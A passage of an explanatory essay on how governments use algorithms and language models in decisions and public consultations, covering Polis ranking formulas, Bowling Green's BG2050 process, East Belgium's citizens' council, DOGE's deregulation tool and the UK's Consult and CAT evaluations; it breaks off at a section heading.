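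The directive probably didn't apply to the consultation on Canada's AI strategy, because sorting survey answers doesn't decide anything about an individual. The illustrator would have had more protection if software had assessed her application for an arts grant. Yet the sorting may have affected far more people through its influence on policy. None of the three countries' rules does much to address this kind of influence.

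### Evidence first, then a vote

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, proposes a stricter procedure in which governments first decide whether an algorithm should be used at all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that they commonly allow risky algorithms as long as a person oversees the results, although most research suggests that people oversee algorithms badly.

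In the first stage, the agency writes a public justification. It first checks whether the use is one that no safeguard could make acceptable, which is how Green sees facial recognition by the police. If the use isn't forbidden, the agency examines how much the decision depends on discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests for the particular task, its code and training data are open to scrutiny, and the data measure what they are supposed to measure, and he asks for stronger proof when the stakes are higher.

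Where discretion matters little and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would rely mainly on the algorithm, and he warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. Where discretion matters a great deal and the algorithm is unreliable, he thinks people should decide alone. They should also decide alone in mixed cases, unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. Robodebt was a mixed case because the law left little to discretion, but the algorithm relied on annual income, which was a poor substitute for fortnightly income.

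If officials will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests starting with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on ordinary people, then running experiments with the officials who would use the algorithm. After adopting it, the agency would keep monitoring its use, for example by checking whether officials overrule the algorithm more often for one racial group than for another.

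In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval. Green's model for local government is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. City departments that want a surveillance technology must report to the city council on its uses and effects. The council discusses the report at an open meeting and accepts or rejects the proposal. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the procedure already used for American regulations, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and explains how it responded to them.

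He expects this to change who is blamed when something goes wrong. After a false match by facial recognition led the Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the police chief and the technology's suppliers blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. If he had needed approval to use the system, he would first have had to sign a document explaining why his force should use it.

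#### What approval costs

Such a procedure takes time, and delay hurts people too. In 2021 the UK's National Audit Office reported that the government had underpaid about 134,000 pensioners by more than £1 billion, partly because staff had made mistakes with complicated rules and outdated computers. If a program could have calculated those pensions correctly, taking a year to review it would have let the underpayments continue for another year.

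Green limits the burden of his procedure by requiring it only for high-stakes uses. Part of the argument then becomes which uses count as high-stakes, since an agency in a hurry has a motive to classify its tool as low-stakes. A public register of all tools, including low-stakes ones, would let outsiders dispute the classification. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons lists Chile, Connecticut, Helsinki and Amsterdam among the places with such registers.

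Elected members may also lack the knowledge to judge what they are approving. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that democratic control doesn't require the public to guide every technical decision, and that a deliberative body can call expert witnesses. He adds that the body needs experts who disagree with each other, or they will end up in control. Much of what matters is also not very technical. A councillor who cannot read code can ask the agency to work through ten real cases at the meeting, and a few of those would have exposed income averaging.

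I have no equally good reply to the problem of party majorities. In a parliamentary system the government normally has a majority, so the members who vote on a minister's tool belong largely to the minister's own party. Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants an authority independent of the executive to supervise the state's use of AI, an idea he takes from the Chinese statesman Sun Yat-sen, who proposed a separate branch of government for control. Such an authority could stop a minister from hiding bad test results, but it could not make a majority care about them. Publication at least gives the opposition, journalists and the courts evidence they can use, and a minister who has seen an adverse report can no longer claim ignorance.

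### A test for each task

An official deciding whether a task is suitable for an algorithm can start with five questions. The table applies them to a pension with amounts fixed by law and to a program that ranks families receiving a benefit by how likely they are to be cheating.

| Question | Calculating a fixed pension | Ranking families for fraud checks |
|---|---|---|
| How much value judgement does the task involve? | Little, once parliament has set the amounts and conditions | A good deal, because someone must weigh money recovered against honest families investigated |
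| Can the agency reverse an error? | Usually, by paying the arrears | In part: it can close the file, but it cannot undo an eviction |
| Who bears the errors? | The pensioner or the taxpayer, depending on the error | Mostly honest families with little money |
| Can someone check the result? | Yes, by hand, from the rule and the person's record | Only for families whom the agency goes on to investigate |
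| Who sets the objective? | Parliament | Often the agency or its supplier |

The pension is a good candidate for full automation under a legal provision that names the task. The agency still needs staff for exceptional cases, such as a woman whose employer lost her contribution records. It must also make sure the program applies the rule parliament passed, because Robodebt would also have looked like simple arithmetic.

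The ranking is harder to justify, even if the program predicts cheating well. Suppose 100,000 families receive the benefit and 1,000 of them cheat. The agency can investigate 5,000 families. If it chose them at random, it would catch about 50 cheats. If it chose the families the program ranks highest, it would catch 500, but the other 4,500 families would be honest. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an investigation does to them. A letter asking for a payslip is a nuisance, but a family whose payments stop for three months may lose its home.

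The agency can therefore change the answers by changing the process. It can keep paying families until an investigator finds evidence of fraud. It can also investigate some families at random, which shows how much fraud the program misses and whether it singles out one kind of family without good reason. Parliament can set the program's objective and decide which data it may use. If the agency cannot accept such conditions, it can select all cases at random instead, which is cruder but treats everyone alike.

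Section 35a would not apply to this task, because a ranking is not itself a decision addressed to the family. Canada's directive would apply, since it covers assessments that feed into a decision. Green's procedure would require public approval if the stakes were high enough.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a computer program called Diella would join his cabinet. It had begun as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government was not delegating final decisions to it. These two statements are difficult to reconcile, because a program that awards contracts makes final decisions.

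Parliament's vote to ratify the cabinet on 18 September 2025 did not settle which tenders Diella may handle or by what criteria, though it might seem to give the program more democratic approval than most government software has. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that the government also did not name a person who would be legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The opposition has taken that question to the Constitutional Court.

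Prosecutors investigating rigged tenders have charged the head of the state agency that built Diella. ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used Diella for wrongdoing. In practice, Diella's work has been much more limited than its title suggests. Radio Nacional's *NY Times përDiellën* describes it as helping citizens apply for services online, which removes an opportunity for officials to demand bribes.

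A year after the appointment, the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications were only just complete. It is unclear when procurement will start using AI. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said it would begin "within the autumn", according to the October headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026). The Media and Information Agency's government press notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, reports only that she aims to include AI by the autumn of the following year. In mid-November Diella, still titled minister, presented a plan for centralised purchasing in a video, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

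## Deciding who sets the agenda

Suppose a city council asks residents where to build a car park, and a properly authorised tool sorts their answers without mistakes. The residents have still had no say in whether the city needs a car park, because whoever wrote the question had already decided that.

### The power to leave things out

Political scientists used to study who held power in a town by listing its big controversies and recording who got their way. Dahl did this in New Haven, Connecticut, in the 1950s and found that different people prevailed on different issues, so no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method misses disputes that never become controversies. They argued that a group also has power if it can confine public debate to matters that do not threaten it.

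"Two Faces of Power" (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) describes a professor who is angry about a university policy and decides to attack it at the next faculty meeting, but then says nothing. He may fear seeming disloyal, or expect that nobody will back him or that his proposal will be shelved. Anyone who counted votes at that meeting would find no conflict, and therefore no sign of power.

Dahl later made control of the agenda one of his criteria for a democratic process, and his imagined plot by the property owners works in this way. But silence is hard to use as evidence, because the professor's quiet colleagues may be content, and a researcher cannot easily observe an issue that nobody raises. Online consultations help a little, because the organisers can keep every statement submitted, and outsiders can then compare that record with the list that reached the government. However, the record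 includes nothing from people who never took part.

### How the order of votes can pick the winner

An agenda can also decide the result even when it includes every option. Imagine a council of three members with money for one project. Ana ranks the options library, bus route, park. Ben ranks them bus route, park, library. Carla ranks them park, library, bus route.

Ana and Carla prefer the library to the bus route. Ana and Ben prefer the bus route to the park. Ben and Carla prefer the park to the library. Every project therefore loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such voting cycles in 1785.

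The chair holds two votes, and the winner of the opening vote faces the remaining project:

- Library against bus route, then the park: the library wins the opening vote and loses to the park.
- Bus route against park, then the library: the bus route wins the opening vote and loses to the library.
- Park against library, then the bus route: the park wins the opening vote and loses to the bus route.

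The project that enters the voting last always wins, so a chair who knows the members' preferences can decide the result by setting the order in which projects enter.

Members who see this coming can vote tactically, but the chair can still steer the outcome. If the park enters the voting last, Ana, who likes it least, can back the bus route in the opening vote, and the bus route then beats the park. A chair who wants the park and expects such tactics puts the library last instead. Ben, who likes the library least, then backs the park in the opening vote, and the park goes on to win.

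Michael Levine and Charles Plott reported in 1977 that they had tried something similar on their own flying club, which had to choose a fleet of aircraft. They designed the agenda to produce the fleet they wanted, and the club voted for that fleet.

A chair can change the winner by choosing the order of votes only if majority preferences form a cycle, or at least if voters don't know one another's preferences. If one project would beat each of the others head-to-head, it wins in any order as long as members vote sincerely. A chair who opposes that project then has to keep it off the list, so control over the list is a more dependable power than control over the order.

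### How Polis ranks opinions

When thousands of residents submit thousands of proposals, there are too many to vote on two at a time. Software can rank the proposals instead, and officials then read from the top of the list. Whoever chooses the ranking formula has much the same power over the agenda as the chair of a meeting.

Polis is the best-known software of this kind. The Computational Democracy Project, an American nonprofit, develops it and lets anyone use it for free. It became famous in Taiwan, where civic hackers and the government used it on issues such as the regulation of Uber. Narayanan (2026), in *Mayor Mamdani, Here's What Mass Engagement Looks Like in Practice*, writes that the Taiwanese process covered more than 28 issues and that 80 percent led to government action. She doesn't define "action", and she is not a neutral source because she has overseen Polis consultations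 for close to a decade.

Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, and Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, describe how it works:

1. The organisers set a topic, and participants write statements about it of up to 140 characters. They cannot reply to one another.
2. Polis shows each participant a selection of other people's statements. The participant agrees, disagrees or passes.
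3. Polis arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Nobody can vote on everything, so it fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement.
4. With 500 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 500 dimensions. A standard method called principal component analysis flattens this space into a two-dimensional map, moving the points as little as possible.
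5. A clustering method sorts the points into groups by placing a centre for each group so that people lie close to their own centre. According to *Bridging Systems* (2023), Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number that fits best.
6. Polis scores each statement by how far all the groups agree with it.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula for the score. Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement, then multiplies the groups' estimates together. Each estimate is the group's "agree" votes plus 1, divided by all its votes on the statement plus 2, so a group with no votes counts as 50 percent.

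Suppose Polis finds one group of 900 people and another of 100, and everybody votes. The figures below leave out the adjustment, which hardly matters with this many votes. Statement X is that the city should ban street vendors. Ninety percent of the large group and 10 percent of the small group agree, which makes 820 people, or 82 percent overall. Statement Y is that the library should open on Sundays. Sixty-five percent of the large group and 70 percent of the small group agree, or 65.5 percent overall.

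A majority ranking puts X first. Multiplying gives X a score of 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 and Y a score of 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.455, so Y comes first.

Other designers score a statement by its support in whichever group likes it least. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) ranked people's responses this way before a language model turned the highest-ranked into policy clauses. A third statement, Z, which asks for more street trees, shows that this rule can also give a different result from multiplication.

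| Statement | Group of 900 | Group of 100 | Overall | Multiplied | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: ban street vendors | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.09 | 10% |
| Y: open the library on Sundays | 65% | 70% | 65.5% | 0.455 | 65% |
| Z: plant street trees | 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 0.475 | 50% |

The majority ranking is Z, X, Y. Multiplying gives Z, Y, X, and the lowest-group rule gives Y, Z, X. If officials read only the top one or two proposals, the choice of rule determines which ones they see.

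The Computational Democracy Project defends multiplication as a guard against the tyranny of the majority. Even a small group can keep a statement low in the ranking if its members unite against it, however popular it is with everyone else. That seems right for the street vendors, if the hundred people are the vendors and their families. But the formula doesn't account for why a group objects. If X had asked the city to approve a new mosque, and the hundred were people who dislike Muslims, X would have ranked just as low.

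#### Where the groups come from

The score also depends on who is in which group. The same thousand people, with the same votes, could be divided into two groups of 500, each with 450 people from the old large group and 50 from the old small one. X would then be ahead of Y again, with 82 percent support in both groups and a score of 0.67. Y would have 65.5 percent support in both and a score of 0.43.

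Polis draws those groups from votes on every statement, so they may reflect a subject that divides people more than the vendors' ban does. *Bridging Systems* raises the question of how software could tell a deep political divide from a harmless one, such as that between librarians and people who like fishing. Organisers can avoid the problem by fixing the groups in advance, for instance by age or district, but then they decide which divides matter.

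Grossi questions each step used to form the groups. Filling empty cells with averages attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. The method that draws the map was not designed for yes-or-no data. Clustering can leave someone far from the centre of the group that is supposed to represent her. Researchers have developed fairer clustering methods, but Grossi finds that almost nobody has studied which algorithms should run such platforms, and that official reviews do not cover the question.

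People may also see partial results while they are still voting. The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, concedes in *Criticisms of the Methodology* that critics have reasonably asked whether Polis surveys opinion or helps to form it.

An advantage of Polis is that anyone with the votes and the code can repeat the calculation. Nobody can practically retrace a language model's computations, so Grossi would be cautious about replacing methods like Polis with language models, at least when the stakes are high.

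### What a search for agreement leaves out

Ranking statements by agreement across groups is a sensible way to find a policy that most people can accept. It is less suitable for setting an agenda, since a public body often needs to discuss an issue precisely because people disagree about it. An official who reads only the consensus statements will see only safe issues. Bachrach and Baratz thought that powerful groups could limit an agenda to safe issues, consciously or unconsciously, and a ranking formula can do the same even if no group benefits.

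It can also leave out a problem that only a few people have. Suppose an agenda has ten places, and 900 residents support the same ten ideas. The other 100 support none of those and want step-free access to the town hall, which the 900 never think about and do not bother to endorse. A majority ranking leaves step-free access off the agenda. Multiplying the two groups' levels of support also leaves it off, because hardly anybody in the large group has endorsed it.

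Grossi describes a proportional rule that would include step-free access. A resident contributes 1 point for the first idea on the list that she supports, half a point for the second, a third for the third, and so on. A tenth idea supported by the 900 residents therefore adds only 900 × 1/10 = 90 points, while step-free access adds 100. The rule gives a tenth of the residents a tenth of the agenda, provided they agree on something. Grossi also mentions a rule that tries to give as many people as possible at least one idea they support. Either rule seems a better starting point for agendas than consensus, because discussing an issue commits nobody to a particular answer.

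Vague statements do not seem to win more support, even though everybody can agree with "make the city better". *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) compared the ambiguity of statements in four Polis datasets with their support in whichever of two groups favoured them less. More ambiguous statements did no better, and in some datasets they did worse. Among statements written on behalf of groups whose members had started out divided, the more ambiguous ones received fewer "strongly agree" answers and more lukewarm answers.

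*Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that consensus means more when the issue is important to people. People can agree about something that hardly matters to them, and a vote to agree doesn't show how much the voter cares.

Connor, a linguistic anthropologist, has a more basic objection. She thinks consensus comes from people talking to one another, and that Polis, which allows no replies, produces only "illusions of consensus". She quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a Dutch civic association that tried Polis once and gave it up. His group could see no connection between the statements Polis identified as points of agreement. This would have mattered little if the group had wanted an agenda, because agenda items need not be related. The objection is much stronger when a government presents such a list as something the public has agreed on after discussion.

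### Bowling Green, where residents supplied the ideas

Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, had about 150,000 residents at the end of 2025 and expects 233,000 by 2050. In early 2025 the county and a local consultancy, InnoEngine, used Polis to ask people what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years. The consultation ran from 14 February to 17 March, according to *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* by Jigsaw, the Google unit whose software sorted the results.

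Nearly 8,000 people took part. Narayanan writes that volunteers looked for participants in churches, soup kitchens, diners and the queue at the vehicle licensing office. But the organisers collected no demographic information, so it was difficult to tell who was missing, Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050* reported at the time.

Residents submitted 3,940 ideas and cast 1,034,868 votes, according to WNKY's *What Could BG Be?*. That is about 130 votes per participant and 260 per idea. If every participant had voted on every idea, they would have cast more than 30 million votes, so about 97 percent of the possible votes were missing. A group with a tenth of the participants would have cast only about 26 votes on a typical idea, and a percentage based on 26 votes can easily be wrong by almost 20 points.

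Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* reports that 2,370 ideas each won the agreement of at least 80 percent of participants. That much agreement is encouraging, but those ideas made up 60 percent of the total, far more than a county can act on, so somebody still had to choose among them.

About 100 local leaders made many of the choices. They volunteered in eight groups, on subjects such as housing and tourism, and combined the residents' ideas with their own. InnoEngine then condensed the groups' reports into nine priority initiatives, guided by a committee drawn mostly from local government. The result, the BG2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), went to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026.

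Some ideas can easily be traced from the vote to the plan. Doug Gorman, the county's elected head, told Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* that redeveloping the riverfront, which the plan includes, had over 80 percent positive feedback. Others are harder to trace, such as a larger convention centre and hotel, or the first item on the plan's list, a coordinated effort to tell the region's story. The plan gives no vote figures for any of its nine initiatives and doesn't explain how the groups chose among so many popular ideas. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the convention centre came from residents or from the volunteers, who included people from the visitors' bureau and several tourist attractions.

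The county's new comprehensive plan, due in 2027, will guide zoning and public investment. BG2050 (2026), an analysis for that plan, follows residents' votes more closely. It separates ideas that residents support across the opinion groups from ideas they jointly dislike and ideas that divide them. Residents strongly favoured more sidewalks, protection for farmland, and having sewers ready before new houses. They disliked branding the city an "AI capital". Fluoride and nuclear energy drew mixed reactions.

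The analysis marks divisive ideas as possibly needing more discussion, so planners still see ideas that a list of consensus statements would leave out. It is uncertain how far this applies to the most bitter disputes. Narayanan reports sharp disagreement over immigration and LGBTQ rights, and says the city will have to deal with those issues outside Polis.

In Jigsaw's own survey, 90 percent of local leaders said they better understood what the community wanted. Once the comprehensive plan is finished, comparing it with the votes will show more clearly whether residents influenced policy.

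### East Belgium's permanent citizens' council

Belgium's German-speaking Community, which has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, lets residents control an agenda without using AI. In 2019 its parliament created a permanent citizens' council of 24 members, who serve for 18 months. The Community now draws them by lot from people who have sat in one of its citizens' assemblies.

Parliament, the government or 100 residents can propose topics, but the council chooses which one to take up. It then convenes an assembly of 25 to 50 randomly selected residents, who study the topic and make recommendations. The first assembly worked on nursing care, and later ones took up inclusive schooling and housing.

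Parliament keeps the final say on policy, but it has to discuss the recommendations with members of the assembly. Politicians must give reasons for any they reject, and a year or so later they have to report on what they have done.

The council can handle only a few topics a year, and 24 people may overlook something that one of 8,000 would have mentioned. But its members can ask each other why a topic matters, and they can take up a problem that only a few residents have. The two methods would work well together. In Bowling Green, a council drawn by lot could have chosen among the 2,370 popular ideas, with advice from the volunteer groups.

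### Software that picks rules to repeal

A government also sets an agenda when it chooses what to undo. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team President Trump had created to cut spending and regulation, had built an AI tool to find federal rules to repeal. Thubron's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that the tool was meant to analyse around 200,000 rules, with the goal of eliminating half of them. According to a DOGE presentation described in Geek News Central's *DOGE has built an AI tool* (2025), the housing department had used the tool for decisions on 1,083 sections of regulations, and the consumer finance bureau had used it to write "100% of deregulations".

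Trump had promised voters deep cuts in regulation, so the general direction had a democratic mandate. But hardly any voter can have had a view on each of 200,000 rules, and the choice among them depended on what the tool searched for. It reportedly searched for rules that the law no longer required. Congress often allows an agency to make a rule without requiring it to, so the tool could select a lawful and useful rule. In his own executive order, Trump had asked for a broader review, including whether a rule's benefits justified its burdens, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*.

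Staff can correct such a list if they have time to read it. Lambert reports in *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* that one housing department employee said the tool had misread the law in a couple of places and wrongly found that a rule went beyond its statute. Checking 100,000 proposed repeals with the same care would take many employees.

Members of the public can usually object to a repeal during a comment period beforehand. A presidential memorandum argued that agencies could repeal certain rules immediately, without a comment period. Where agencies did receive comments, DOGE planned for them to use the tool in responding, so the same software would help choose a rule for repeal and help answer the people who defended it.

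DOGE's target date, 20 January 2026, has passed. In November 2025 the head of the federal personnel office told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body. Agencies have kept changing rules. Brookings' *Tracking regulatory changes in the second Trump administration* covers a selection of these changes up to July 2026. It is unclear how many of the repeals began with the tool, or whether agencies still use it. When the Post's report appeared, the White House said only that it was exploring "all options", according to E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI*. An agency could clarify this for its own repeals by stating in each proposal whether software selected the rule and, if so, by what test.

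### Ballot initiatives written with AI

In some countries and American states, citizens can put an issue on the agenda themselves by collecting enough signatures to force a public vote. The political scientist David Altman regards such initiatives as a safety valve for grievances that parties ignore. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) expects AI to make them cheaper and more frequent, because it can draft the law, find likely supporters and write each one a different appeal.

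His main illustration is a fictional campaign in a European country in 2029. The campaign, whose funding is opaque, uses AI to stir up anger about immigration, draft an initiative for mass deportations and organise the collection of signatures, doing in days what used to take years. Invented personas then flood online debates, and the measure passes with 58 percent of the vote. The story shows how such a campaign could work, but it is not evidence that one has succeeded.

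Cheaper drafting is not bad in itself. A tenants' group that cannot afford a lawyer would benefit more from it than an industry association that already has several. Making signatures easier to collect is more of a concern. Meeting a signature requirement shows that a proposal has support, and the effort of collecting the signatures also shows that some people care enough about it to stand outside a supermarket for weeks. If software does most of that work, the same number of signatures is weaker evidence of how much anyone cares. Campaigns that pay people to collect signatures have already weakened this test in some places.

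Altman proposes watermarks on AI-generated material, AI platforms run in the public interest, and independent audits. These might help voters judge a campaign, but they wouldn't stop a well-funded group from filling the ballot with measures. Raising the number of signatures required would hurt the tenants more than the industry association. It might be better to require signatures from many districts, or a longer period between the last signature and the vote, so that opponents have time to organise. Oregon has also used small panels of randomly selected voters, who study a measure and publish their findings for other voters.

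### Five choices to publish in advance

The organiser of a consultation has to make the following choices and should publish them before it opens. An organiser who picks the ranking rule afterwards can see which proposals each rule would favour.

| Choice | Bowling Green | East Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the question? | The county and its consultancy | The citizens' council |
| How does a new issue get in? | Any participant submits a statement | Parliament, the government, council members or 100 residents propose it |
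| What decides the ranking? | Agreement in the vote, then the judgement of the volunteer groups | The council's own discussion |
| Who may override the result? | The volunteer groups, the consultancy and the county | Parliament, when it decides on the recommendations |
| What reply do people get? | A public report and a plan, without reasons for leaving ideas out | A public discussion, with reasons for each rejection |

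The question should let people reject its premise. Bowling Green's question more or less assumed growth, but a resident could still write that she wanted less of it. The Canadian ministry wrote 26 questions about its AI strategy, so the illustrator could raise another subject only by fitting it into an answer to one of them. Showing a draft to a few likely opponents of the policy is an easy way to find out what the draft leaves out.

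Participants need a way to raise new issues and enough time to vote on them. A statement submitted on the last day of a Polis consultation will collect few votes, however good it is. Organisers can stop accepting statements a week before voting closes and make sure every statement gets a minimum number of votes from each group before they rank it.

Officials should publish the ranking formula, the number of groups and the anonymised votes so that others can recalculate the list. They can also publish the list that a second rule would have produced. If an issue ranks near the top under one rule and near the bottom under the other, officials should review it before dropping it. Reserving a few places for issues that matter greatly to a small group would protect people who need step-free access, for example.

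Somebody must be able to override the ranking, because a popular proposal may be illegal or unaffordable. That person should be named and should record a reason for each override. The same should apply to moderators, because deleting a statement as abusive or duplicate removes it from the agenda more completely than any ranking formula does.

By a date announced at the start, the government should respond to each leading issue on the list, saying whether it will act, will not act or has not decided yet, and why. It should do the same for the issues that divided people most, even if the answer is only that the council will debate them in the spring.

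## Turning thousands of public comments into a list of issues

Participants in a Polis consultation do part of the sorting themselves, because they write short statements and vote on one another's. Most government consultations instead ask open questions, and the written answers can range from three words about the buses to four pages. Before officials can rank the issues, somebody has to decide what the issues are and count the comments that raise each one.

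Analysts usually read a sample of the comments, list the themes they find, and then mark which themes each comment mentions. Two British tools now use language models for most of this work. The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the UK government, built Consult for use across departments. The Department for Transport built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, which researches AI and data science. Both teams have published their test methods, but the Canadian ministry did not explain how it arrived at its 90 percent figure.

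### From comments to counts

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) and the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describe much the same procedure:

1. The software generates themes. A language model reads the answers to a question in batches and lists the themes it finds, and a further pass merges duplicates. Officials supply background so that the model can interpret the answers.
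2. Officials edit and approve the themes. They can add, remove, reword, merge or split them.
3. The software assigns each comment to any approved themes that fit. Officials can check these assignments and correct them.
4. The software reports how many comments raise each theme. Officials interpret the figures, choose quotations and write the report.

People have the most influence at step 2, when they approve the list of issues, because the software then fits every comment into that list. Under CAT's procedure, officials therefore read a random sample of the original comments before they approve anything, and checking how the software sorted the comments is optional. In Consult's evaluations, officials approved the themes, and reviewers then checked the sorting one comment at a time.

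Approving a list is hard work. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, followed four Scottish officials who used Consult for a consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The officials said that each round of edits was as difficult as the last, and they feared that the themes had to be perfect because nobody could change them later. When reviewers checked how the software had assigned answers to themes, they marked 14 percent of answers as raising something not on the list. Some of these marks were mistakes, but the reviewers concluded that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's first, longer list and were lost when the software condensed it and the officials edited it. The software seldom flagged these gaps, using the label "Other" 47 times compared with the reviewers' 793.

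### How grouping changes the ranking

Suppose a town receives 300 comments about potholes, 220 about bus fares and 200 about how often the buses run, so potholes rank first. If an official merges the two bus themes into "bus services", and no comment mentions both, the merged theme has 420 comments and potholes drop to second place. If 150 comments mention both fares and frequency, the merged theme has 270 comments and potholes stay first.

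All of these versions rest on a correct reading of the comments, and both groupings are valid. A councillor dividing money between roads and buses needs the merged figure, while one setting fares needs the separate ones. The Scottish officials split a theme about all the characteristics that equality law protects, such as age and disability, into a separate theme for each characteristic. That gave them the detail they needed but made each theme smaller than the original.

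An official who wants buses at the top of the list can therefore put them there by combining fares and frequency into one issue, without reclassifying any comments, much as a committee chair can pick a winner by choosing the order of votes. Departments can guard against this by settling the list of issues before anyone sees the counts and by publishing every merger and split. They can also report both the total and its parts, such as 420 comments on buses, of which 220 concern fares and 200 concern frequency.

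Correcting how individual comments are classified can also change the order of the themes. For one Scottish question, Consult assigned 318 answers to the leading theme and 277 to the next. After reviewers made corrections, the first theme had 250 and the second had 329. The top three themes stayed the same, as Makinson and colleagues report, but their order changed, so a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have received a different answer.

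### Recall, precision and F1

Both teams measure accuracy by comparing the software's themes with a person's. Suppose the tool assigns themes A and B to a comment and the reviewer assigns A, B and C. Precision is the share of the tool's themes that are right, here 2 out of 2, or 1. Recall is the share of the right themes that the tool found, here 2 out of 3. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

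F1 = 2 × (1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a tool cannot score well by ticking every theme. If there were 12 themes and the tool ticked them all for this comment, recall would be 1 and precision 3/12, or 0.25. Their ordinary average would be 0.63, but F1 would be 0.4.

Both teams calculate F1 for each comment and then take the average, so that long comments don't dominate. But this also means that rare themes hardly affect the score. If one comment in a hundred raises a theme and the tool misses it every time, the average falls by at most 0.01, so a tool can have an excellent F1 score and still miss a small group's issue completely.

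### Consult and the disability benefits consultation

In 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions consulted on reforming health and disability benefits. It tested Consult before deciding whether to use it on all the responses. A team of 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions. Reviewers saw each answer next to the themes Consult had assigned to it, and changed any themes that seemed wrong.

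Two reviewers separately checked the same 1,000 answers to each question, and their final lists of themes matched with an F1 score of 0.710. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes. Reviewers next checked 70,738 answers, with one reviewer per answer. They left Consult's themes unchanged for 73 percent of the answers, and Consult's F1 score against their final lists was 0.816. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

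The comparison supports a weaker conclusion. Experts commented on the themes between the two phases, so the scores may be based on different lists of themes. More importantly, every reviewer started from Consult's result. Suppose Consult ticks themes A and B, one reviewer adds C and another adds D. Each reviewer's list scores 0.8 against Consult's, but only 0.67 against the other reviewer's. Reviewers who edit the same result will usually end up closer to it than to each other, unless they make the same corrections.

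Reviewers made large corrections to the themes Consult assigned to one set of answers. The answers came from a campaign website that asked three questions, including how losing PIP, a disability benefit, would affect people's lives. When two reviewers checked each answer, Consult's agreement scores with them were only about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers' score with each other was about 0.48. In the next phase, with one reviewer, Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator for AI called these results encouraging but did not explain the increase. Either a better list of themes or fewer corrections by the reviewer could have caused it. A blind evaluation, in which people assign themes without seeing the tool's result, would have helped to separate these explanations.

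The median review took 19 seconds. Many answers were short, and those that reviewers finished within five seconds averaged 14 words. Nineteen seconds is enough to confirm an obvious theme, but perhaps not to notice a missing one, particularly since people tend to accept automated results. Still, reviewers did correct the results, adding 19,047 themes and removing 6,498, which suggests that Consult leaves themes out more often than it adds wrong ones.

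They marked 4.5 percent of answers "none of the above", meaning the answer made a point the list did not cover. The Incubator for AI took this as reassurance that the list had no major gap. That is nearly 190 answers for an average question. The list has lost little if those answers make 190 different points, but if most make the same point, it lacks a theme that thousands of people may share across the full consultation. Someone should read the answers together to find out which is the case.

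#### Two earlier tests

Consult also sorted more than 50,000 responses for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 percent of the time. But matching either of two groups is easier than matching a particular one. *Insights*, the Incubator for AI's list of its publications, gives a fairer figure, reporting that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64 to 69 percent of responses.

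Consult did less well in a small 2024 test in which people labeled the answers themselves. According to *DSIT*, the tool's official transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, two policy advisers labeled 200 answers to each of three questions, and a senior adviser supplied the reference themes. The two advisers matched the senior adviser's themes 70 to 73 percent of the time, and Consult matched them 62 percent of the time. The advisers also made procedural errors, such as skipping an answer, in about 2.5 percent of cases.

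### Blind and non-blind tests of CAT

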